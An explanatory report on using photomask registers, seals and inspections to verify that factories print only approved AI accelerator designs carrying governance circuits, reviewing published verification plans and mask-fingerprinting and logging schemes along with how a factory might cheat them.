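# Photomask sets as a control and accounting point for verifying chip designs

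## What a mask set is and what it would be asked to prove

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a plate of quartz or glass that carries the pattern of one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine shines light onto the plate to project a smaller image of the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Chips have many layers, so a factory needs dozens of different photomasks to print one design. These plates form the design's mask set, which the factory can use to print the same chip many thousands of times.

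Photomasks are of interest to AI governance because chip production depends on relatively few of them. States or companies might agree that factories will print only approved designs of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, and that those designs must include certain circuits. A verifier, acting on behalf of the parties, would then have to check what the factories print. Finished accelerators number in the millions and end up all over the world. The American chip designer NVIDIA alone sold about 4.5 million in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The masks for one design number in the dozens and stay in the factory and in the mask shop, the plant that made them, so the verifier might learn a good deal by tracking them.

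Using mask sets to verify chip designs assumes that nobody can mass-produce a chip without masks for it. This assumption holds well enough, because although an electron beam can draw a pattern directly on a wafer without a mask, the method is slow. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports that when the eBeam Initiative, an industry forum, polled experts from 40 companies, only 18% expected the method to be used in at least one production step by 2021.

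### From layout file to wafer

Chip designers finish by producing a layout file, a digital drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip, usually in GDSII or OASIS format. The shapes are parts of transistors, wires, and the vertical connections between wiring layers.

A plate that copied those shapes exactly would print them badly, because the features on a modern chip are so small that light blurs them, rounding corners and shortening lines. Engineers therefore use optical proximity correction, which distorts the shapes in advance so that the blurred print comes out close to what the designer drew. Photronics, an American mask maker, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that the technique compensates for the limits of light and keeps edges where the original design put them.

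Some layers have lines too close together to print in one exposure. For these, the factory uses multi-patterning, which builds up a single layer from several masks or from repeated processing of one coarse print. The finished pattern can therefore look very different from the one on the mask. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip foundry (a factory that prints other firms' designs). They inferred that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides, removes the lines themselves and then repeats the process, which leaves a grid of transistor fins about 32 nanometres apart that does not appear on the mask.

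After correction and any splitting, software converts the shapes into mask data, which are instructions for the mask writer, the machine that draws the pattern on a plate. An approved design exists in two digital forms, the layout file and the mask data, and the plate matches only the mask data. Anyone checking a plate against a layout has to know or redo the steps that turned the layout into mask data.

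The rest of the mask shop's work is physical. In the usual sequence, as Photronics describes it, the writer exposes the pattern on a mask blank, which is a coated but unpatterned plate, and the shop develops and etches the exposed areas. The shop then inspects the plate for defects and for conformity to the customer's design data, repairs what it can, and cleans the plate. If the mask needs one, the shop fits a pellicle, a thin transparent film that keeps dust far enough from the pattern to stay out of focus. After a final inspection, the shop sends the mask to the customer. A set may arrive in more than one delivery, because customers sometimes require the masks for the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the design data.

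A scanner, the usual type of lithography machine for advanced chips, projects the first mask onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time until it has covered the wafer. The factory then etches the printed pattern, or deposits material in it, and repeats the process with the next mask. After using the whole set, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, each one chip's worth of patterned silicon.

### How many masks, and at what price

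Chipmakers rarely publish the number of masks in a set, so most figures are estimates. The best survey is old, covering ten mask makers' output from mid-2016 to mid-2017. Semiconductor Engineering reported its averages as 76 masks per set for processes from 7 up to 11 nanometres, 65 for 11 to 16 nanometres, and 25 for 130 nanometres and above. (The nanometre labels are trade names for generations of technology and do not necessarily match the size of any part of the transistor.) WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses roughly 87 masks at 7 nm and 81 at 5 nm.

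The count fell between those two generations because TSMC moved more than ten layers to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets one exposure print what previously took several. McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, read about 75 masks for the 5 nm process off an unlabelled TSMC chart and quoted an independent cost modeller's figure of about 70. By the same reading, the set would have exceeded 100 masks without EUV. A range of 70 to 90 masks is a reasonable working estimate for either generation at TSMC. SMIC has no EUV scanners, and Ahmad and Wagner found that the multi-patterning it uses instead raises the mask count, so its most advanced sets are probably at the upper end of that range or above it.

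Mask set prices are just as uncertain. In November 2016, the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD put a set at $2 million at 28 nm, $4 million at 14 or 16 nm, and $8–10 million at 7 nm, according to lecture slides by Baas of the University of California, Davis. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, an industry analysis from mid-2022, says a set costs more than $10 million at 7 nm and is heading for about $40 million at 3 nm. A 5 nm set presumably falls in between. Prices also drop as a process ages. Sets for 45 nm chips cost over a million dollars when they were new and cost far less now, Photronics' chief technology officer said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*.

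The cost of a mask set would discourage a small run of undeclared chips but would hardly affect a large one. A $10 million set adds $10,000 to the cost of each accelerator in a run of 1,000, but only $100 in a run of 100,000. For comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator. An agreement on AI chips would mostly concern large runs, so it could not rely on the price of masks for enforcement.

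### Why one mask often carries one design

The scanner's optics limit the exposure field, the rectangle that a single exposure can print. Its maximum size is 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres), according to *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a product page from ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV scanners. The scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold in each direction, so the pattern on the mask can measure up to 104 by 132 millimetres. This fits on the industry's standard EUV mask, which is 6 inches (152 millimetres) square, according to van Gerven (2024) in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*.

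A designer of phone chips can fit several copies of a die into one exposure field. Designers of AI accelerators tend to want as much silicon as possible, and Epoch AI puts the largest logic die that a factory can print at about 850 square millimetres. NVIDIA describes the two compute dies in its Rubin accelerator as "reticle limited", meaning that the exposure field limits their size. A mask for such a die has room for only one copy of one layer of one design, so each exposure prints one die. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 of these dies.

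That simplifies the bookkeeping, since a plate either belongs to the approved design or does not. Smaller dies complicate it. Huawei built its Ascend 910C from two dies of about 665 square millimetres, each needing its own field, but the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400, again by Epoch AI's estimates. Two dies of that size total about 800 square millimetres and would fit in one field if their proportions suit (26 by 15.4 millimetres each, for example). A factory could then put the approved design in one half of the plate and a different design in the other, so a check would have to cover the whole plate.

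Newer equipment complicates the count in the opposite direction. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* states that the company's High-NA scanners, which print finer detail, have a field half the size of that on its earlier EUV machines. At 26 by 16.5 millimetres, the field is too small for the largest AI dies, so a factory using High-NA for such a die would have to join two exposures to complete a layer. TechSpot reports that ASML plans a larger, 12-inch mask that would let these machines print chips as big as today's largest.

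One accelerator can also depend on several mask sets. Rubin puts its input and output circuits on separate small dies, and many accelerators place their dies on an interposer, another piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Each distinct die has its own layout and masks, so an agreement would have to name the dies whose masks it covers.

### What the plates would have to show

A governance feature is circuitry that an agreement requires on a chip. It might, for instance, report the chip's identity to an inspector or limit what the owner can do with the chip. The parties would want to confirm that the feature is present before chips leave the factory, because nobody can add a circuit to a die after it is printed. Every chip in a production run also has the same design, so one check at the factory could cover the whole run. Checking the chips later would require a search through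 data centres in many countries.

Masks can support only part of that check. They determine which circuits exist on the die, but whether the feature works may depend on software and secret keys loaded later, and the masks contain no information about either.

For the circuits themselves, a verifier needs four conditions to hold: the approved layout contains the governance feature, the mask data derive only from that layout, the plates match the mask data, and the factory exposes its wafers with only those plates. Chip engineers can check the first condition by reviewing the layout before any plate exists. Mask controls apply to the other conditions, and the parties could use three such controls.

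Registering means recording every approved mask in a mask register, a list that the verifier holds or shares. An entry would give the plate's serial number, its layer and version, and a hash of its mask data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Because customers give mask makers their designs in confidence, it is useful that a hash lets a verifier confirm later that a file is the approved one without keeping a copy. The hash identifies only the file, so somebody still has to show that the plate was made from it.

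Sealing means controlling who holds the plates and when the factory may use them. It could involve tamper-evident cases, locked storage, and a rule that scanners load only registered masks, with the scanners' logs as a check.

Inspecting means comparing the pattern on a plate with the approved mask data. Mask shops already check every plate they sell, but against data the customer supplied. If that data were for a chip without the governance feature, the plate would still pass. An inspection for an agreement would therefore need its reference data from the register.

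### Two ways to break the rule

These controls have to catch two forms of cheating. In one, the factory operator might order a complete undeclared set of 70 to 90 extra plates to print either a chip without the governance feature or an unapproved design. The declared set would stay in its cases with nothing wrong with it, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. The verifier would have to find the unlisted plates or notice that the factory had printed more wafers than the declared plates account for.

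The alternative is a partial replacement, in which the factory keeps most of the declared set and swaps one or a few masks for altered ones. The transistors of the governance feature would still appear on the die, but a changed wiring layer could leave them disconnected or hold their output at a harmless value. This gives a cheat less freedom, because the untouched masks determine most of the chip, but it is much cheaper. At $10 million for 76 masks, the average mask costs about $130,000, and even if masks for the finest layers cost several times that, a few of them would cost a small part of the price of a set. A verifier who spot-checks the declared masks could easily miss the altered ones, particularly if the factory keeps the originals for inspection days.

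The term second mask set covers both violations in what follows.

### Duplicates and revisions in honest production

Factories may hold more than one plate per layer or change a plate, so an extra plate is not necessarily suspicious.

Part of the reason is maintenance. EUV masks reflect light, so the light passes through a pellicle twice, and a film that transmits 90% loses about a fifth of the light. Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory-chip maker Micron, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that Micron does without pellicles for this reason. As a result, it has to clean its masks more often, and it keeps duplicates so that the scanners can keep running while masks are away for cleaning or inspection. Pellicles may make more sense for AI chips. In the same discussion, the lithographer Harry Levinson said that a factory probably does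 want a pellicle for an 800-square-millimetre GPU, to avoid defects that kill the chip. When one die fills the field, a speck in the wrong place on the mask can ruin every die that the mask prints. But EUV pellicles wear out, perhaps within a week, and the factory has to inspect the mask again after each change. With or without pellicles, factories often take masks out of their cases, which would complicate any system of seals.

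Masks also wear out. TSMC has worked on making EUV masks last longer before they need repair or replacement, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update*. In the 2017 survey, mask makers' average yield for EUV masks was 64.3%, or roughly one reject for every two good plates. Yields have probably improved since, but a register that listed only the masks a customer accepted would leave out the rejects, which may carry most of a working pattern.

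A duplicate has the same mask data as the original, so its hash should match. Revised masks are harder to deal with. The same survey found that errors in data preparation were the leading cause of returned masks, at 28%. Correcting such an error changes the mask data without changing the designer's layout.

Designers also change their layouts, often after the first chips come back from the factory. SemiAnalysis notes that each new version needs at least some new masks, generally for the critical layers. Intel went through six revisions before it could ship its Ice Lake server chip. The successor, Sapphire Rapids, had reached twelve versions by mid-2022 and was still not ready for volume shipment. NVIDIA and AMD generally need far less time than Intel, but NVIDIA has also had to change masks late. In August 2024 it said that production problems with its new Blackwell accelerator had required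 a change to the GPU mask to improve yield, the share of dies that work (Fortune, 2024). Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that no functional changes were necessary, according to Quartz.

Sometimes a whole mask set changes for honest reasons. TSMC lets customers move a 7 nm design to N6, a later version of the process, with the same die size and fewer masks. A customer that does so has two legitimate mask sets for what the chip's buyer would consider much the same product.

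A verifier who held only hashes could not tell these cases apart from cheating. The corrected data error, the Blackwell yield fix and the move to N6 would each add new hashes to the register, and so would a revision that disconnected the governance feature. To tell them apart, the verifier would need access to the mask data, or someone all the parties trust would need to compare the old and new versions and report which shapes had changed and whether any belonged to the governance feature.

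## What published verification plans say about checking chip designs at the factory

Researchers have published several plans for verifying an international agreement on AI, and most of them would send inspectors into chip factories. None of the six plans discussed here mentions registering, sealing or inspecting masks at the factory. The usual approach is to inspect the factory to determine how many chips it makes, and to examine a sample of chips to check that they have the right design. One plan also suggests locking the factory's equipment to a single approved design, which is the idea closest to a mask control.

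### Counting what the factory makes

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states could keep verified accounts of their AI chips, using methods with precedents in nuclear arms control. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that such accounts are feasible, not as a policy recommendation. Each state would have to ensure that the most advanced AI chips on its territory keep certain design features, including a unique identifier. It would also have to report those chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation.

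A factory could cheat by making more chips than it reports. To catch this, Baker would fit instruments to the chip-making machines or their power supply, watch the factory's purchases of materials, and monitor its gates continuously. Inspectors would also search for undeclared machines and compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms. (Baker calls the last of these "design information verification", a nuclear term that refers to the design of the facility and has nothing to do with the design of a chip.)

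Masks would fit into this scheme with little change, although Baker does not mention them. The gate monitors would already be looking for chips going out and for machines or machine parts coming in, so they could look for masks too if the mask shop is outside the gates. Purchase monitoring could also cover masks and mask blanks.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a simpler count. Inspectors would record which lithography machines a factory has, since the most advanced chips require EUV machines, and estimate its maximum output from the number of machines or the floor area. The paper foresees that a factory might evade this check by hiding some of its manufacturing capacity. But a factory could also use a second mask set on declared scanners during declared hours, without hiding any capacity. An estimate of maximum output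 would not reveal which designs the factory had made.

The most recent plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Article VI would require monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Monitoring would also cover factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. Any factory where monitoring was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

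Published verification plans describe factory checks as manageable because so few factories are involved. By their account, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants run the 5-nanometre processes behind most AI chips. According to the plans, a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, but inspectors could tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip by its large memory and its circuits for matrix multiplication. That may be enough for counting AI chips, but it would not show whether a chip lacked a governance feature, since versions with and without the feature would have the same memory and much the same arithmetic circuits.

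This gap matters less for the draft treaty than for the other plans, because the treaty relies at first on tracking chips to declared sites and verifying their use there, with inspectors present. It treats circuits built into the chip as a later improvement. Article VIII would also make a mask register easier to run, because it lists the design of faster or more efficient AI chips as restricted research. If the parties enforced this restriction strictly, legitimate design changes would become rare, and any new mask set for an accelerator would be suspicious. Scher and colleagues do not draw this connection.

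### Checking a sample of the chips

Counting chips does not establish what is on them, so Baker proposes "tampering detection inspections" in the appendix. Inspectors would pick chips at random by their identifiers, at storage sites soon after production and later in data centres, and check them for tampering. Baker does not explain how an inspector would recognise a chip that had left the factory without the required feature.

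In a footnote, Baker suggests that inspectors might examine the chip-making machines directly, to confirm that they are built to put the desired devices on the chip from the start. Baker expects this to be harder, more disruptive and more threatening to commercial secrets than examining chips. The machines may also be the wrong thing to inspect, because the chip's design is on the masks. Inspecting masks would address the same concern more directly, though the worries about secrets and disruption would remain. Baker's estimate that inspections would be affordable assumes that inspectors can verify a factory's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

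Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could sample some chips earlier, "potentially midway through production", to check whether they contain the agreed mechanisms. The paper gives no further detail. An inspector would have less material to strip away from a half-finished wafer than from a finished chip, because the wafer's latest layer is at or near the surface. But the later layers would not exist yet, so a factory could pass the inspection and then bring in an altered mask for one of the upper wiring layers. To detect this, inspectors would need samples from several stages, or a finished chip as well.

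Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate the review of a design from the inspection of a factory. International inspectors would check the chip design for backdoors that would let someone circumvent the governance measures. They would then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips matched the design, and might have to repeat these tests many times during development. A small group of experts from each country might do the work, under strict security to keep the designs from leaking.

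In the same report, Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each measure is and estimate how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They rate physical inspection of factories High, at under one year. They rate two other measures Medium: evaluating designs and testing sampled chips, at one to four years, and documenting the custody of components along the supply chain, at one to three. They call these figures quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. All the figures assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

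The ratings are hard to reconcile because factory inspection is supposed to check, among other things, that the factory is implementing the agreed on-chip measures. An inspector on the factory floor cannot see whether a circuit is present on a die, so that part of the job depends on the slower work of evaluating designs and testing chips. The quick rating is more plausible for the rest of the inspector's job, such as auditing inventories, installing cameras and interviewing staff. Checking mask serial numbers against a register would be similar work, unlike inspecting the patterns on the masks.

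*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest technical account of checking a chip against its design. It splits the task into two comparisons. The verifier must show that the layout on the manufactured chip precisely matches the layout its maker claims, and that the claimed layout implements the claimed circuit and nothing else. For the first, laboratories already have a method called delayering, in which they remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. Experiments have tested how well this works. For the second, engineers can extract the circuit from the shapes in the layout or rerun the software that produced them. Rerunning the software for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and it may not give the same result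 twice.

Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the original design description as an open research problem. They also point out that a security circuit might be a decoy, present on the chip but not functionally connected to the rest of it. An inspector who checked only that the circuit was in the right place would miss this.

Mask controls could replace part of the comparison between a chip and its claimed layout. If the plates match the layout and the factory uses only those plates, the chips should match too, and inspectors would have to cut up fewer of them. Comparing the layout with the circuit would remain as hard as before. The RAND paper allows for "oversight of manufacturing" in addition to delayering or in place of it, but does not describe what the overseers would do. Its appendix mentions mask-making equipment only to suggest that a microscope with many beams could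 scan chips faster, citing a commercial mask writer that uses 260,000 electron beams.

### Locking the equipment to one design

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers production in more detail than any of the other plans. The report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit alongside an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done, or enforce rules on it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. Rival states could rely on the hardware only if they were sure that nobody had weakened it during manufacture. The section "Overseeing Production" explains how they might make sure of this.

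Equipment at the factory that makes the guarantee processors could be "locked to produce only that design". A representative of the international body running the agreement would have to authorise any switch to making a different chip. Cameras would watch the site continuously, and each major bloc of states might keep one person there at all times. The factory would strictly control access and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies.

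Every finished guarantee processor would then go through automated testing by someone other than its manufacturer. Chips from each production line would go to different test sites at random, so that an attacker who had corrupted one site could not steer altered chips towards it. Shipments between sites would travel in tamper-evident packaging. Finally, inspectors would take a small random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for harsher tests. Aarne and Petrie calculate that, at this rate, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Inspectors would feed the sampled devices unexpected inputs and try to trigger the self-disabling mechanism. They would also image some of the chips in great detail to compare them with the expected design, but not all, because thorough imaging is expensive.

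According to the paper, these layers would make cheating extremely difficult. An attacker would have to compromise several pieces of manufacturing equipment while overseers watched, corrupt the random assignment and a test site, and hope that the final sample missed the altered chips. The first step looks easier than the paper suggests, because someone who can swap a mask does not need to compromise several machines. That person would still have to get past the later layers.

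Aarne and Petrie do not say how the lock would work, and they hedge it with "potentially" and "however feasible". Most machines in a factory coat, etch or polish the whole wafer and would do much the same for any design. This suggests that locking a factory to one design would largely mean controlling which masks its scanners will accept, although that is an inference and not part of their proposal.

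The international body would keep the mask register, and each scanner would store a digitally signed copy. The scanner would read the identifier on every plate at loading and reject any plate that was not listed. To print a new design, the factory would apply to the body's representative, who would review the design and add its plates to the register. A signature on the updated register would then serve as the outside authorisation that Aarne and Petrie call for.

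Such a lock would have weak points. A cheat could copy an identifier onto a different plate, so somebody would still have to check the pattern. The factory's engineers and the scanner's manufacturer both need access to the machine for maintenance and software updates, and either could try to bypass the check. Any machine that draws directly on wafers with an electron beam would need a separate lock. In principle, a factory could also change a chip by skipping or altering a processing step while using only approved plates. Aarne and Petrie want outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production safeguards and earn rewards for succeeding. Trying to get an unlisted plate past a scanner would be a good test.

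The lock also suits a guarantee processor much better than an accelerator. Scher and Thiergart note that such a processor could be far less powerful than an AI chip, so a small dedicated production line might be enough, with one design and one mask set to control. Accelerators come from large factories that print chips for many customers. If such a factory had 100 active designs at 80 masks each, the register would need 8,000 entries before counting duplicates and revisions. Most of those masks would be for products outside the agreement, but the scanners would still have to recognise them, and someone would have to confirm that none was for a disguised accelerator.

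What mask controls can verify also depends on whether the governance feature is built into the accelerator. If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, the factory prints the accelerator with the same masks whether or not anyone later attaches the processor. Mask controls could then protect the guarantee processor's design and help to count accelerators, but inspectors would have to watch the assembly line to see that the two were joined. Scher and Thiergart expect a separate processor to be quicker, and think that building its functions into the AI chip would be desirable in perhaps three to five years. Inspectors could check for the feature in the accelerator's own masks only after that change.

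For factories that make accelerators, Aarne and Petrie propose lighter measures. States would register the factories and some of their equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each machine was on the line where it was registered. Aarne and Petrie do not say how an inspector would tell which chip a line was making. Checking the masks in and around the scanners would be a sensible first step.

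### What the plans take for granted

All six plans require inspectors to get into the factory, or at least to its gates, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that this needs permission from the states under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart assume both strong political support for an agreement and an adversary prepared to spend billions of dollars on breaking it. Both can be true, because a government may want an agreement to bind everyone but itself. Under these assumptions, the factory's cooperation could be a pretence, and a mask register that it filled in by itself would be worth little.

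The plans also concentrate on sites that states have declared. They rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret factories. They do not list mask shops by name among the sites to be declared. Scher and Thiergart propose registering facilities in key parts of the supply chain after a study of the bottlenecks, and this registration could cover mask shops. If it did not, an inspector might know every mask in a factory's store but not how many others exist.

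Random sampling relies on a similar assumption, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. If a factory replaced a few masks in a declared set, the altered chips would mix with the rest, and a sample might expose them. Chips made with a complete second mask set could leave by another route and never enter the pool being sampled, so imaging the samples would not find them. Measures that track the factory's activity, such as gate monitoring and production instruments, might find them, as might records of which masks the scanners had used, if anyone added such records.

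Finally, every comparison requires an approved design, and the plans include little about keeping that design up to date. Aarne and Petrie envisage one standard design for the guarantee processor, which would probably rarely change. Accelerator designs change often, and a late correction such as the one NVIDIA made to Blackwell would leave inspectors with an outdated layout. None of the plans specifies who would approve a revision, how quickly they would have to decide, or whether the factory could keep printing in the meantime.

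## Ways to tie a finished chip to a registered mask

A mask register helps a verifier only if someone can match its entries to finished chips. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, mainly to help chip designers catch a foundry, or a rogue foundry employee, altering their designs. Some proposals involve recording how a layout is turned into a mask. Others involve checking the chip for deliberate or accidental marks that only the registered mask would have printed.

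### What each entry would prove

For each design, a register could hold a hash of the layout file, a hash of the mask data for every mask, and a record of every physical plate. (This has little in common with the legal registration of mask works, which protects layouts from copying.)

The layout hash identifies the design that reviewers approved, but it is of little use for checking plates, because the factory legitimately changes the design before anyone writes a mask. Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, describe how foundries add, remove and modify shapes to suit their machines, for example by widening lines that are too fine to print. Optical proximity correction and multi-patterning change the data further, so a hash of the mask data would never match the layout hash. The mismatch would not show whether the factory had made only legitimate corrections or had also cut a wire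 in the governance feature.

The hash of the mask data identifies the file that went to the mask writer, but someone still has to establish that this file derives from the approved layout. A verifier could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This would require the factory's correction software and settings, which are trade secrets, and the software would have to give exactly the same output each time. It would probably be easier to simulate what the mask data would print and compare the result with the layout. Factories already run these simulations to catch errors in their corrections. The verifier would then sign a statement linking the hash of the mask data to the hash of the layout.

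Nobody can compute the file's hash from the plate, because measuring a plate gives an image with small errors, not an exact copy of the file. An inspector would have to use a mask inspection tool to compare the plate with the mask data, and then record which plate had passed. The plate's imperfections would identify it better than a serial number, which someone could copy. A 2010 patent, *Secure photomask with blocking aperture*, proposes building a memory into the mask to record its defects, the exact positions of its features and other measurements. A detector could also check the plate's "scattered light thumbprint" to show that nobody had replaced it.

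The same patent notes that a mask's pattern cannot be encrypted, so anyone who holds the plate can measure it or print with it. It proposes adding a film that stays opaque until the mask receives a valid code. Such a film might stop a factory from using a registered plate without permission, but the factory could still make a second mask set without it.

### Committing to a design without disclosing it

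A chip designer could register a hash of the layout file long before showing anyone the layout. The hash is typically 256 bits, far too short to contain the design, but it commits the designer to one file. If an inspector later asks to see the layout, the designer hands it over and the inspector recomputes the hash. A match shows that the file has not changed since registration.

To cheat, the designer would need two layouts with the same hash, one with a working governance feature and one without. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts with a sound 256-bit hash, far more than any computer could make.

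A rival who already knew most of a layout could guess the rest, hash each guess, and compare the result with the registered hash. The designer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the inspection. The register would also need a standard form for every file, because GDSII files contain dates and can list the same shapes in a different order, so two files that would print identical chips can have different hashes.

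The designer could also divide each layer into tiles, hash each tile separately, and register a single hash of the list of tile hashes. An inspector could then recheck the governance feature by viewing only the tiles that contain it, using the hashes of the other tiles to confirm that the viewed tiles belong to the registered design. This would keep most of the layout secret during routine checks.

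However, someone has to examine the whole design once. A hash commits the designer to a file regardless of its contents, so a layout with a decoy governance feature would pass every later check. The reviewers could not examine only the relevant tiles, because a circuit elsewhere on the chip might bypass the feature. After the review, other people can use the hash to rely on the reviewers' work without seeing the design.

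### Logging every change to the layout

Bloom, Narahari and Simha published a scheme in 2010 for handling differences between the layout and the mask. Under the scheme, the factory can edit the layout but must report every edit to the designer.

The scheme relies on a trusted platform module, a security chip that holds a secret signing key and a few memory slots for hashes. Software can add data to a slot only by asking the security chip to combine it with what is already there:

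new value = hash(old value, new data)

The final value depends on every item and on the order in which the software added them. Anyone with the items can repeat the calculation, and the result will differ if any item is missing or altered.

The designer first sends the factory an encrypted layout. At the editing workstation, the security chip hashes the logging software, to show that nobody has replaced it, and adds the hash of the original layout. As an engineer edits the file, the software logs the changes, the engineer's login, the location and the time. The security chip adds this log to the chain of hashes and signs the result. The designer receives the log and the signed value, repeats the calculation, and can check the edits for anything suspicious.

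The workstation that converts the layout into mask data checks the signature, adds a digest (a compact summary of the shapes on the masks), signs the result, and sends it to the designer and the mask writer. A security chip in the mask writer then adds a serial number for the production run and signs again. If an employee adds an extra circuit after the last reported edit, the next machine's digest will not match the designer's records. Bloom and colleagues do not settle what would make an effective digest.

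Finally, the mask prints the hash on the chip. The mask maker can draw it as a small image in an unused area, which someone can later read with imaging equipment. Alternatively, the designer can include a small read-only memory with gaps in its wiring, and the mask maker closes the gaps that correspond to ones in the hash. A tester can then read the hash through one of the chip's pins. Either way, the hash cannot cover the part of the pattern that contains it, so the register would need a separate hash for the finished mask data.

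This takes up very little space. Bloom and colleagues allow 16 bits for the login, 8 for the location, 32 for the time and 256 for the hash, or 312 bits per log entry. Three entries per mask would take about 936 transistors, and 80 masks would take around 75,000, on a chip that has tens of billions. A designer could use even less space by printing only the final hash, but then a mismatch would not show who made the change.

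### When the factory's owner is the adversary

Bloom and colleagues assume the factory's owner is honest, because the owner has legal and financial reasons to provide a trustworthy service. They assume the attacker is an employee who can install different software but cannot tamper with a computer's hardware or edit a finished mask. They call the scheme a first barrier and acknowledge that a resourceful employee might get around it.

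A state-backed owner could defeat this scheme in several ways. The factory supplies the hash of the approved editing program, so it could supply the hash of a rigged one. It could also open the workstations and try to extract the signing keys, since trusted platform modules are not designed to withstand physical attack. The easiest method would be to prepare the second mask set on computers without logging software.

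The factory could then print the correct hash on the undeclared chips, because anyone who has seen a printed hash can copy it onto another mask. Adding a digital signature would not help, because the factory could copy that too. An inspector could not recompute the hash from the chip either, because microscope images do not reproduce the exact file. A correct hash on a chip therefore shows only that whoever made the mask knew the hash.

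The scheme also depends on the designer to check the logs. Under an international agreement, the designer and the factory might belong to the same state and both want to remove the governance feature. The verifier would therefore have to receive the logs, and would probably want to control the machines that produce them. Bloom and colleagues mention a tamper-resistant processor as a more secure and more expensive alternative to the trusted platform module. With such hardware in a mask shop under outside supervision, the scheme could provide a good record of how the declared masks were made, but it would provide no information about masks from another shop.

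### Marks that are hard to find

IBM's engineers have tried to make the mark itself difficult to copy. Their patent *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024) describes tiny protrusions along the edges of some lines on a mask, which print as slightly rough edges on the chip. Under a microscope, the protrusions on the mask would look like ordinary flaws.

The protrusions stick out by 1 to 50 nanometres and repeat every 1 to 1,000 nanometres. The mask maker varies their size and spacing across the mask and puts at least one marked line in each part of the circuit, such as a processor core or a block of memory. Replacing part of the circuit is then likely to remove the protrusions there. The mask maker can keep the protrusions in a separate file, which the mask writer draws in an additional pass, so a thief who obtains the circuit file will not have them. A register would need a hash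 of both files.

To check a wafer, the customer directs an electromagnetic signal at the marked places and analyses the reflection. This gives several measures of roughness, which can be added together to form a signature. The expected signature comes from test wafers that the customer has printed with the genuine mask under controlled conditions. A representative at the factory could check the first finished wafer before approving the rest of the order, then test later wafers at random in case someone changes the mask.

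IBM has also patented an electrical fingerprint that fills the empty areas between circuits on a mask, where an attacker might add something, with extra wiring of known resistance, capacitance or inductance. Probes measure this wiring on the wafer, possibly after each layer, and the factory discards the wafer if the values are wrong. The measurement is quick, and the fill leaves less room for added circuits. But an attacker may only need to cut an existing wire to disable a governance feature, and that would not change the electrical properties of the surrounding fill. The test wiring can also go in the strips between chips, where it would be lost when the factory cut the wafer into dies.

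The protrusions would catch some changes that the electrical test would miss, but they have a similar weakness. A cheat could copy the whole mask, including the protrusions, and alter one connection a short distance from the nearest marked line. IBM's patent describes finding all the marks among billions of features as nearly impossible, but the cheat would not need to know which features are marks to make an accurate copy. The method also requires the customer to trust the mask maker. A state-backed factory with its own mask shop would have the file containing the protrusions and could write any number of identical masks.

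A patent describes a design but is not evidence of how well it works in the field. This one includes electron microscope pictures of protrusions on masks and wafers, and a chart of how the measured roughness changes with the spacing of the protrusions. It gives no error rates and describes no attempt to fool the test.

Independent work gives some support for the physical principle. Wang, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *EUV lithography*, deliberately wrote rough edges on an EUV mask and exposed wafers with it. The roughness reached the wafer, although the optics filtered it, and it grew when the dose or focus was off. Defects began to increase once the roughness on the wafer exceeded 2.4 nanometres (measured as three standard deviations). A mask maker would therefore need marks strong enough to measure but weak enough not to ruin chips. The smallest spacings in IBM's range are also far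 too fine for a scanner to print as separate protrusions.

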